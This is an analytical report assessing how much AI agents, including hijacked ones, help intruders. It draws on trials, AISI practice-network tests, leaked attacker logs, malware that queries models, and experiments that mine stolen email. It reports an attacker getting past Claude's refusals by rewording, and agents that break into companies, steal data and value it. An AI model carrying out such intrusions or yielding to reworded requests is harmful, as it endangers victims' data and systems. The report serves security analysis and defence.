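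The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave people some basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every task. An intruder who has already broken into a machine needs less of that kind of help than someone starting from nothing.

The models in the trial included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well out of date. Participants also used them as chatbots, so they got advice but had to act on it and check the results themselves. Refusals slowed them down too. Half the people with AI met at least one refusal, and a fifth of everyone with AI needed three or more follow-up messages.

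Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. People in the original trial had eight hours and almost always failed the harder challenges. The researchers' instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

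Chance can't explain a difference that large, but the models were newer than those in the trial, and they acted on the target themselves instead of advising a person. One model also built on progress that another model had left on a target, so at least one of the times may be too short.

The challenges were Capture the Flag exercises, in which contestants prove they have succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text, so they need little judgement to tell whether an attack worked. A stolen database has no such marker, and a beginner may not know whether it is complete, current or worth anything. The retest is strong evidence that an agent can plan and carry out an attack of this size, but weak evidence that a beginner could rely on the agent's account of the results.

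The 72-hour contest between teams with AI agents and human-only teams gives some evidence about checking. The organiser, Hack The Box, set 36 challenges in nine technical fields, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5%.

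The agents therefore seem to have helped ordinary teams more than excellent ones, but the weakest teams did not always benefit. Some lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Less experienced teams also struggled to direct their agents and check their work. Hack The Box sells security training, so it has a commercial reason to stress the value of skill, but the finding is consistent with the false claims in Anthropic's espionage case.

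### Tests inside a practice network

A practice network is a better test of the post-compromise stage. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes an early prototype that took over accounts in a practice network built on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and logins. The exercise was what security testers call an assumed breach, meaning that it started from a foothold. Happe and Cito saw a benefit for organisations that can't afford professional testers. Such a tool would also help criminals who can't afford professional intruders.

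Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to separate planning from execution with Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general decisions into working commands. Anthropic reports that even without the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better in simulated network attacks than the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, although Anthropic had not designed Sonnet specifically for hacking. Both models are old, but the result matters for hijacking because a model that a company bought to write code or read contracts may also be able to hack.

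AISI has built several practice networks of increasing difficulty. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, involves an attack on industrial controls. AISI gave results for both in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for a harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

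| Practice network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Mythos Preview made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, and its lead over GPT-5.5 may be luck. The Zero Energy result is more striking because both Astra models got through that network without human help, even though it has stronger security controls and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest public models in December 2026, but AISI tested it with its cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results.

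The models did better on separate tasks than on whole networks. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that AISI expects to take a human expert eight hours or more, and it did so every time, even with a small computing budget. The same model failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts. A model that can carry out difficult steps evidently can't always keep a long attack on course.

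Small errors add up over a long attack, so an agent that can catch its own mistakes is much more likely to finish. If an agent got each of 32 equally difficult steps right 95% of the time, it would complete all of them only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If it also noticed and corrected half its mistakes, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the whole attack about 44% of the time. The real steps are not equally difficult, because the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

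Other studies from 2026 found agents less dependable than the Zero Energy result suggests. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) concluded that leading systems could not yet reliably complete an attack from start to finish. In August, *RangeFactory* (2026) reported that agents were substantially better at the early steps of an attack than at continuing from one machine to the next. The first conclusion no longer holds for the Astra models on at least one network. *RangeFactory*'s finding is harder to dismiss because it comes from 1,148 practice networks, whereas AISI's newest result comes from one.

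An agent that completes a practice network alone has done all the planning, execution and checking, but the researchers chose its goal. A beginner inside an unfamiliar company may not know what is worth stealing.

### The attacker who breached 14 companies

The inexperienced attacker who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex worked from someone else's server. The server's owner downloaded his working folder, which held more than 1,000 recorded sessions, and passed it to OALABS, a security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the sessions, which are an unusually full record of what the agents did for him.

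Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who gave Claude short, vague instructions and let it work out the rest. Claude researched the companies' exposed services, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed that it had gained access and collected data. After each success, it wrote a report explaining how it had got in and estimating what the stolen data was worth. The agent therefore did most of the planning and execution and some of the checking.

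The agents did not make up for the attacker's carelessness. He ran them on a server he didn't fully control, which is how the researchers got his logs. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. While investigating a suspected break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The logs contain no evidence that he made money, and Hughes and colleagues found that forum users also had difficulty doing so.

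Claude blocked the attacker nine times and Codex once, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He got past most of the blocks by rewording his request. In the Nx attack, Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one session can include many requests. This attacker was also there to respond to each refusal, while the Nx malware ran unattended. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were already at least a generation old when OALABS wrote, so newer models may refuse more or less often.

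One case can't show how often beginners succeed, and researchers could study this attacker only because he was careless. Cisco's Talos security team recovered a larger collection of logs, but again only because attackers accidentally left them exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these attackers had all levels of skill, so a competent break-in by an agent is a poor guide to the skill of the person directing it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who studied 832 accounts for Anthropic, likewise question whether technical sophistication still shows how dangerous an attacker is.

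Much of the recorded work also consisted of breaking into companies from outside. An intruder with host access has already done that, so the case probably overstates how much an agent would help after entry.

### A stolen agent and a hijacked one

The attacker chose to use Claude but did not set up the agent himself. It had belonged to a software developer who used it on a rented server for website design and other harmless projects. Somebody compromised the server on 2 February 2026 and copied all of it to a machine the attacker controlled on 16 February. OALABS could reconstruct this because the intruder used Claude during the compromise and the agent recorded it. The attacker's folder also held other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests he routinely took over other people's agents.

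This is close to hijacking, but the attacker used the agent against other companies instead of against its owner. He gained a working agent that somebody else had set up. The developer's permissions and any information the agent had about the developer's projects were of no obvious use against the 14 companies.

Sperisen and colleagues note that some people without technical skills may find Claude Code daunting to install. Stealing or hijacking an agent removes that difficulty. But an attacker who can break into a server and copy an agent from it can probably install one too, so the theft more likely saves them money than makes up for a lack of skill.

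An agent that stays on the victim's machine would be harder for a beginner to use than the agents in these tests, because the intruder gets whatever model the victim chose. The model can determine whether the agent succeeds. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, never solved it.

How far an agent gets also depends on how much computing it can use. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at The Last Ones, and an attempt of that size cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose with the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. A hijacker using the victim's subscription could reach the subscription's usage limit partway through the attack.

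The safeguards that AISI switched off would normally be on, and the owner's approval steps and folder limits might be too. A beginner may not know that these settings are why the agent keeps failing, or how to change them. The practice-network results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical result for a hijacked agent, unless the agent has permissions or knowledge of the company that the test agents lacked.

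### Could a beginner use an outside model instead?

A beginner who can get a foothold can usually get a model as well. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make this a strong objection. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimates that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, and found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. Open-weight models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

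These models do not yet match the best closed ones in long attacks. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* judged Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from China, significantly below the leading models. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. AISI can't tell from such figures whether a model stops because it lacks the technical skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan, but a beginner would have trouble helping with either.

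A beginner could therefore get further by hijacking a strong closed model than by using an open one, if the closed model complied. If open models keep catching up at the recent rate, the advantage of hijacking any particular closed model will last only months. But AISI warns that open models may not reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

Criminals can also buy illegal access to closed models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the security company Okta found more than half a dozen such services advertising on crime forums and messaging platforms. One of them, Poison Claude, claimed to offer several Anthropic models at a discount, but its operator could see every customer's requests. Some criminals may therefore prefer a victim's agent, although its provider and owner may also be able to see their requests.

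How much a hijacked agent lowers the skill requirement also depends on how the attacker got in. Put skill on a scale from 0 to 10, and let f be the level needed to get a foothold and g the level needed for the work afterwards. An attacker who does both needs the higher of the two:

skill needed = max(f, g)

As an invented example, suppose f is 4 and g is 7 with scripts, 3 with an outside agent and 2 with the victim's agent. The outside agent lowers the skill needed from 7 to 4. Switching to the victim's agent doesn't lower it further, because the attacker still needs a skill level of 4 to get in.

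The result is different for people who don't have to break in. Some criminals buy access from specialists, and a disloyal employee already has an account. For them f is close to 0, so the victim's agent would lower the skill needed from 3 to 2. That gain is small compared with the drop from 7 to 3 that an outside agent already offers. Convenience may matter more to an employee, who would have to install and connect an outside agent but may already use the company's own every day. The insider in Palo Alto Networks' case asked the company's assistant for help with an attack, even though a public chatbot might have explained much of the same material.

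## Speed and adaptation during an intrusion

A skilled intruder may not need an agent's knowledge but could still use its help to finish sooner. Finishing sooner matters more when defenders are more likely to interrupt the work.

### Speed and the risk of discovery

Let T be the time an attack takes and D the average time before defenders discover an intruder and stop the attack. If they are equally likely to do so at every moment, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected is

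P = exp(−T/D)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With D at four hours, an attack that takes four hours succeeds 37% of the time. Cutting it to one hour raises the chance to 78%. But a script that does its job in five minutes already succeeds 98% of the time, so even an instant agent could add only two percentage points.

Doubling the speed helps most when T is about 1.4 times D. With D still at four hours, halving a job of about five and a half hours raises its chance of success from 25% to 50%. Doubling the speed helps less with much shorter jobs, which usually succeed anyway, and with much longer ones, which usually fail even at the higher speed. For example, halving a 24-hour job only raises its chance from under 1% to 5%.

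Real intruders often have far more than four hours before they are noticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median intruder in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. A median of 14 days corresponds to a D of about 20 days, so cutting a four-hour job to one hour would raise its chance of success only from 99.2% to 99.8%. Speed would still matter for very long jobs. An intruder who needed six weeks to read a company's files would have a 12.5% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 95% if an agent did the reading in a day.

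The model assumes that working faster doesn't make an intruder easier to notice, but an agent can do far more in an hour than a person. Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, reports that CrowdStrike watched an agent belonging to a group it calls Vault Panda run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. If an attack uses n commands and each adds a small risk a of setting off an alarm, the chance becomes

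P = exp(−T/D − na)

Suppose a is 0.001 and D is four hours. A person who runs 100 commands in four hours then succeeds 33% of the time. An agent that runs 1,100 commands in 58 minutes succeeds only 26% of the time, even though it finishes four times as fast.

### Choosing the next step

Adaptation means choosing the next step based on what the last one revealed. A script can do this to a limited extent, because its author can add fallbacks for foreseeable problems. If a password fails, the script might try the next one on a list or give up. An agent could read the error message, work out that the account only works from another server, and look for a way to reach that server.

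People adapt too, sometimes very quickly. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes an intruder who persuaded an employee of a US law firm by phone to grant remote access to a computer. When a firewall blocked the intruder's file-transfer program, the intruder opened an online storage service ten seconds later and began sending files there. CrowdStrike's staff noticed before the theft was complete.

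An agent therefore has to beat a script on adaptation and a person on speed. Suppose a job brings k surprises and the attacker gets past each one with probability h. The chance of success is

P = hᵏ × exp(−T/D)

The table uses invented values for T and h, with D at four hours.

| Method | Time | Chance of getting past each surprise | Success with no surprises | Success with three surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
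| Script | 5 minutes | 50% | 98% | 12% |
| Person | 4 hours | 90% | 37% | 27% |
| Agent | 1 hour | 80% | 78% | 40% |

The script is the best choice for a predictable job. The agent does best when there are three surprises, even though it handles each one slightly worse than the person does. These figures could apply to either the victim's agent or one the attacker brought.

### The intrusion Sysdig recorded

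In the intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026, the attacker brought their own AI agent. The attacker got into a server through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser, and took two sets of cloud credentials. The credentials gave access to a login key stored in the victim's cloud account, which unlocked a gateway server. From there, the agent reached an internal database. Clark reports that the agent copied the database's structure and contents in under two minutes.

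Clark says that the whole attack took "under one hour", but the timeline in the same article covers about 69 minutes.

| Stage | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| First server | 15 minutes |
| Pause | 48 minutes |
| Cloud account | 4 minutes |
| Gateway server and database | 2 minutes |

The pause took up about 70% of the attack. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another, but in that passage says the pause lasted four minutes. The timeline supports the longer figure. If a person caused the pause, a faster agent couldn't have shortened it.

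The quick finish probably made little difference to the risk of discovery. If a person had needed 20 minutes for the work the agent did in two minutes on the gateway server, the chance of completing the whole attack undetected would have fallen from 75% to 70%, with D at four hours.

Copying a database quickly doesn't require an agent either, since standard backup tools can do it without the operator knowing what the database contains. The agent's commands named six tables, so Clark's statement that it took the "full contents" may also be too strong. If the agent contributed anything a simple script could not, it was deciding where to go and what to take.

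### Was the agent choosing its steps live?

Sysdig's researchers didn't have the agent's own records. They inferred from the commands that a language model was choosing each step during the attack, and Clark gives four kinds of evidence:

- The attacker picked out particular tables although nothing on the gateway server identified the application that used the database.
- A short planning note in Chinese appeared among the commands.
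- The commands separated and shortened their output in ways that suit a program reading it, especially a model that can only take in a limited amount of text.
- Later commands used passwords and names that earlier ones had uncovered.

The planning note and the layout of the output suggest that a language model wrote the commands, but they don't show when it wrote them. The attacker could have asked a model to write a script the day before. Clark argues that a prepared script has no "internal monologue", but programmers and language models often leave notes in the scripts they write.

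Clark also argues that a person couldn't have left the note while working from six internet addresses "at sub-second cadence". The timeline shows eight sessions in 113 seconds, roughly one every 16 seconds. A person pasting in prepared commands could keep that pace but would have little time to read each result and decide what to do next.

The choice of tables is also weaker evidence than it looks. Clark treats it as a guess based on what such databases usually contain, but the agent had asked for a list of tables eight seconds before it copied the first one. If that table was on the list, the agent didn't need to guess. Picking from a list would still be adaptation, but a script could do the same by searching for promising names.

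The reuse of earlier results is the best evidence that decisions were being made during the intrusion. Clark concedes that a script with enough code to interpret output could also reuse results, but finds it telling that the attacker did so where it was easy and apparently relied on general knowledge elsewhere.

The strength of the case for a live agent depends on which evidence counts, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a live agent and a prepared script start out equally likely, and each of four independent kinds of evidence is three times as likely to appear with a live agent as with a script. Together they make the odds of a live agent 3⁴, or 81 to 1. If the note and the layout aren't evidence of when the model wrote the commands, the odds fall to 9 to 1, a 90% chance. A live agent is still the better explanation, but 90% is too uncertain to call the answer "clear-cut," as Clark does.

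Clark doesn't say whether the target was a real organisation's system or a decoy that researchers had left exposed to study attackers. Sysdig had a complete record of the commands on the gateway server, which could have come from either a decoy or a closely monitored customer. If the target was a decoy, researchers may have left keys where an attacker would easily find them. The intrusion would then show how an agent chooses its steps, but it would show little about how the agent copes with a real company's defences.

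### Better evidence from later attacks

CrowdStrike obtained more direct evidence in October 2026. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies a group that attacked high-value targets with ARTEX, a free system for running teams of hacking agents, along with the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model. The server controlling the agents sometimes exposed its files to outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), CrowdStrike recovered the agents' transcripts from the server, so its researchers didn't have to infer from the style of the commands that an agent had issued them.

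*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a person directing agents that shared information, changed course when blocked and avoided machines with security software. The group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Not all of them were necessarily compromised, but CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, and Bot Mutiny also lists a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage cites confirmation from a government or victim.

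To adapt this way, the agents in one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone, 14 times the budget AISI allowed for an entire attempt at The Last Ones. At the rates in AISI's cost estimates, those tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker using a cheap model can easily afford this, but a victim's subscription might not cover it.

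*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) summarises a separate CrowdStrike report on four attackers whose agents made decisions and ran commands. Two of the attackers used simple software around the model and still broke into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to larger campaigns was the token budget, not engineering. If so, an attacker gains little from the ready-made software around a victim's agent.

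Other investigators have seen the same change. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group knew of a tool that criminals were advertising for building autonomous agents, but had no evidence that anyone had used those capabilities in an attack. In May, it reported that a suspected Chinese group had used agents against a Japanese technology company. By 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising organisations on how to recover from highly automated intrusions by such agents. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools to carry out intrusions across several kinds of system.

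These attackers all supplied their own agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned in May that intruders with access to an organisation's AI systems could use its internal models and tools to explore the network and steal data on a large scale, but it was predicting this kind of hijacking and did not report a case of it.

### PROMPTSPY and other malware that consults a model

A program can also adapt by querying a model that runs elsewhere. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET discovered, does this with Google's Gemini. It converts the screen layout into text and sends it to Gemini with a goal. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or swipe, and where on the screen to perform it. PROMPTSPY performs the action and sends the new layout, repeating until it reaches the goal.

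This is useful because phone makers arrange their menus differently, so a script that always tapped the same spot would fail on many phones. Early reports described PROMPTSPY using the model for one task, which was to stay in the phone's list of recent apps. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the program receives its goal separately from its main instructions to the model, and concluded that the developers probably intended it for many tasks.

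Ordinary code does much of the other work. For example, PROMPTSPY covers its uninstall button with an invisible layer so that tapping the button does nothing, and it can replay the owner's unlock pattern. Neither task requires a model to interpret anything unfamiliar.

PROMPTSPY contacts Gemini with the attacker's own access keys rather than hijacking an agent, and the model has no special rights on the phone. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets, but the developers had prepared for this by building in a way to replace the keys remotely. Google found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its official store. Its report does not give the number of infected phones, so PROMPTSPY is better evidence of what malware can do than of how often it succeeds.

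Google's reports distinguish malware that attackers have used in operations from malware that still looks experimental.

| Malware | What the model does | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| HONESTCUE | Writes code for the next stage while the malware runs | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTFLUX | Changes the malware's own code | Experimental |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless decoy code before the attack | Used against Ukrainian organisations |
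| QUIETVAULT | Lists files through the victim's agent | Observed in operations |

None of these programs needs to adapt much. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM contain code that a model wrote in advance, and the model makes no decisions during the attack. QUIETVAULT, the malware from the Nx attack, used the victim's agent only to produce a list. The most adaptive attacks investigators have seen in real use come from attackers' own agents, such as those running on ARTEX, not from malware with a model attached.

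### How fast intruders spread after entry

CrowdStrike measures what it calls breakout time, the time between an intruder's entry and the first lateral movement. CrowdStrike gives these averages for criminal intrusions:

| Year | Average breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes |
| 2022 | 84 minutes |
| 2023 | 62 minutes |
| 2024 | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | 29 minutes |

The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds. When it announced the figures, CrowdStrike linked the fall in breakout times to attackers' use of AI, an explanation that also suits its business. Its head of intelligence, Adam Meyers, said that AI was "compressing the time between intent and execution".

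The timing only partly supports it. The average was already falling in 2022, and ChatGPT didn't appear until the last weeks of that year. Between 2021 and 2024 the average fell by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025. AI might explain some of the remaining nine minutes of the drop, but so might a change in which gangs were active or how they got in.

Better use of stolen logins is a plausible cause of the longer trend. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020. An intruder who logs in with a valid password and uses the company's own remote-access tools can move to another machine without first breaking its defences. Similarly, CrowdStrike (2026) says that the time attackers take to exploit newly published flaws was already shrinking before the most advanced AI models appeared.

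Some of the quickest thefts don't involve lateral movement. The law-firm intruder, CrowdStrike's example of how theft can begin within four minutes of entry, took files only from the first computer and the shared folders that computer could reach. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (August 2026) describes another group that also began with a phone call and went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Once the group controlled an employee's login for several online services, it could download data without moving to another machine.

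Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant reports that the median time before this hand-off fell even more steeply, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. This makes the hand-off nearly immediate without any human or AI having to explore the network faster.

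Such hand-offs are also uncommon. They occurred in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant found that other intruders stayed hidden longer, often on network equipment that security software doesn't monitor. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches became "the direct result of AI".

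Attackers used agents much more in 2026, so AI may explain more of the speed in that year's averages when companies publish them. Meyers told Nicole that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that. But the interview was at CrowdStrike's own conference, and Meyers didn't compare these attackers' breakout times with those of attackers without agents, which would test AI's effect on speed much better than a yearly average.

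### When a hijacked agent would be faster

An outside agent running the same model should adapt about as well as the victim's agent. Hijacking therefore saves time mainly when the victim's agent already has connections or information that an outside agent would have to acquire. If an outside agent needed ten minutes to set up for a one-hour job and D were four hours, avoiding that delay would raise the chance of success from 75% to 78%.

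Hijacking an agent could save more time on a job that crosses several of the company's systems. Suppose an intruder wants one customer's records, and finding them means following a support ticket to a software project and then to a database. An agent that works with all three every day may already have the connections and some notes on how they fit together. An agent the intruder brought in would have to discover each system, find a way to log in and learn how to use it.

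If the victim's network blocks outside AI services but allows the company's own, an attacker who doesn't hijack the agent has to use a script or a person instead. A hijacked agent could do better than either on a task that involves several surprises.

Attackers whose malware infects many machines at once could save the most time. If exploring a computer takes a person an hour, exploring 1,000 would take one person 1,000 hours. The victims' agents could explore them all at the same time, at the victims' expense. Outside agents could also work in parallel, but the attacker would have to pay for them. The Nx attacker used victims' agents in parallel, but for a job that a script could have done.

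### When it would be slower

A script is faster than an agent for anything the attacker can specify in advance, such as copying saved passwords, collecting files of a known type or encrypting a disk. At the Vault Panda agent's pace of one command every three seconds, opening 10,000 files one at a time would take more than eight hours. The agent could write a script to do it, but an intruder who already had one could skip that step.

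Refusals slow an agent down, and approval steps can remove much of its speed. An intruder at the keyboard may be able to approve each action, but then has to stay and watch. Unattended malware may stall waiting for approval, as some of it did in the Nx attack.

Usage limits could be worse because they may stop the agent partway through a job. With D at four hours, a one-hour job would have a 78% chance of finishing undetected, but that would fall to 22% if the agent had to stop for five hours until the victim's allowance renewed. A person who needed four hours to do the same job without a break would have a 37% chance.

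An attacker's own agents are also better suited than hijacked ones to a long campaign against many organisations. The ARTEX agents shared information under one operator's control. Agents hijacked from different victims would have different models, permissions and memories, and any of them might stop working when its owner closes the laptop.

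## Searching by meaning

A script is the fastest way to find anything the attacker can describe in advance, but some of the most valuable material on a victim's machine is hard to describe that way. In a recorded phone call from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, one speaker asks another to "get a little creative and come up with the reason to go down". The speakers seem to be planning an unnecessary shutdown to manipulate the energy market, but a search for "fraud" or "illegal" wouldn't find that sentence. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had a language model review 680 Enron recordings, and it flagged this call as possible market manipulation.

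### Targeting by intent

A script selects files with a test that its author wrote beforehand, such as a file type, a name containing "password" or sixteen digits in a row. With targeting by intent, the intruder states a purpose and the agent works out what on that machine matters for it. For example, an intruder might ask what would hurt the company most in its current lawsuit, which could be a laboratory result at one company and a joke between two managers at another.

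Attackers already give their own agents instructions like this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets. Very often they didn't understand the victims' systems or know how to find the valuable information in them, and left that to the model.

Searching by meaning is the best candidate for a new capability, because no script could do it. An agent's speed and its help for beginners improve on things that scripts or skilled people could already do. To find a planned merger in a folder of meeting notes, an attacker used to need a person to read them. Intelligence services could always pay for readers, so for them the change is mostly in cost. A gang with 10,000 infected machines couldn't have hired enough readers at any sensible price.

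SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware*, however, calls language models "an operational accelerator, not a revolution". This fits searches for passwords, which older tools can also find, but it fits less well for secrets with no recognisable form, which couldn't be searched for automatically before. The Nx attack doesn't settle the question, because the malware mostly prompted its victims' agents to look for files by name and type.

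### Breadth and depth

Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals have had to choose between depth (putting a lot of effort into attacking one valuable target, such as a bank) and breadth (running the same attack on as many people as possible). Ransomware suits broad attacks because almost everyone wants their files back, so the criminals don't need to know what the files contain.

The paper uses a simple equation for what an attack is worth to someone who wants money:

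value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of developing the attack

An attacker with many victims could use a language model to make more money from each one. The model could read each person's messages and photos to find what that person would pay most to protect. Someone with good backups has no reason to pay to get their files back but might pay to hide an affair.

Reading also costs money, so the attacker should do it only when it raises the average profit per victim by more than it costs per victim.

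### What the experiments found

Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 Enron employees. They first searched for passwords, using language models and an older type of tool that companies use to prevent leaks. The older tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The older tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. At those prices, the model justified its extra cost if a password was worth more than 40 cents to the attacker.

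The gap was wider on translated and scanned documents. When the researchers translated 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords, the older tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. In scanned government files on the Kennedy assassination, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, while the older tools found 142.

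Passwords and social security numbers still have a recognisable form. For a harder test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's entire mailbox and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a coworker, from emails in which he discussed groceries with one woman and arranged secret meetings with another.

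That search would have cost several thousand dollars for all 150 mailboxes, or $20 per mailbox if the total was $3,000. At that price, if the affair was the only secret worth money, the man would have had to pay more than $3,000 for the attacker to make a profit. Carlini and colleagues concluded that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to make a profit, but they expected falling prices to change that. A ninefold fall, the low end of the range they cite for the previous three years, would cut the cost to about $2 per mailbox.

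This cost was the main obstacle the researchers found, and hijacking removes it for the attacker because the victim pays for the model. All the experiments used models that an attacker would have to pay for or run, so they don't show how a victim's agent would respond to such a request.

The results have other limits. People emailed passwords more often in 2002, and Carlini and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact counts. The Enron emails are public and widely used in research, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Nobody had a full list of the employees' secrets, so we don't know how many secrets the model missed.

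### Criminals have begun to sort victims with AI

In 2026 this kind of analysis began to appear in criminal products. According to UT Austin RSOC's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* (2026), criminals never read most of the data they stole, which protected people whose machines looked unremarkable. The malware kit Dolphin X now advertises an "AI Profiler" that ranks stolen machines by value. The advertisement is evidence of demand for this feature, but not of how well it works.

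*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a similar case, VOLTA, an infostealer that Cisco's Talos team found. It steals credentials, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, then uses language models to profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. *The VOLTA infostealer*, an episode of the team's podcast Talos Takes, explains that this appeals to attackers because stealing large amounts of data is easy, but working out which victims are worth the effort is slow and tedious.

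Extortionists also use AI to choose their threats. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a criminal who let Claude decide which data to steal and analyse victims' finances to set the ransom. Snape (2026), in *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, reports that lawyers at the firm Kennedys have seen established gangs send victims AI-written analyses of their legal risks. The practice isn't yet widespread, and the analyses may rest on guesses about what data a company would normally hold. One quoted the maximum fines without considering the kind of data involved. Extortionists can apparently benefit even from a poor search if the victim panics before checking the results.

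These criminals could choose their own models, which a hijacker can't do.

### How well a small model sorts files

Fleshman and Lucas measured the small model in Chrome on several sorting tasks. One was to flag files that contain credentials. They scored it with three standard measures:

recall = real targets flagged ÷ all real targets

precision = real targets flagged ÷ all files flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

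A search with high recall misses little, and one with high precision raises few false alarms. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

The first test used 500 files, half with credentials and half with realistic decoys, such as placeholders where a password would go. Recall was 0.93 and precision 0.65, for an F1 of 0.77. When ordinary source files replaced the decoys, recall stayed at 0.93, while precision rose to 0.90 and F1 to 0.91.

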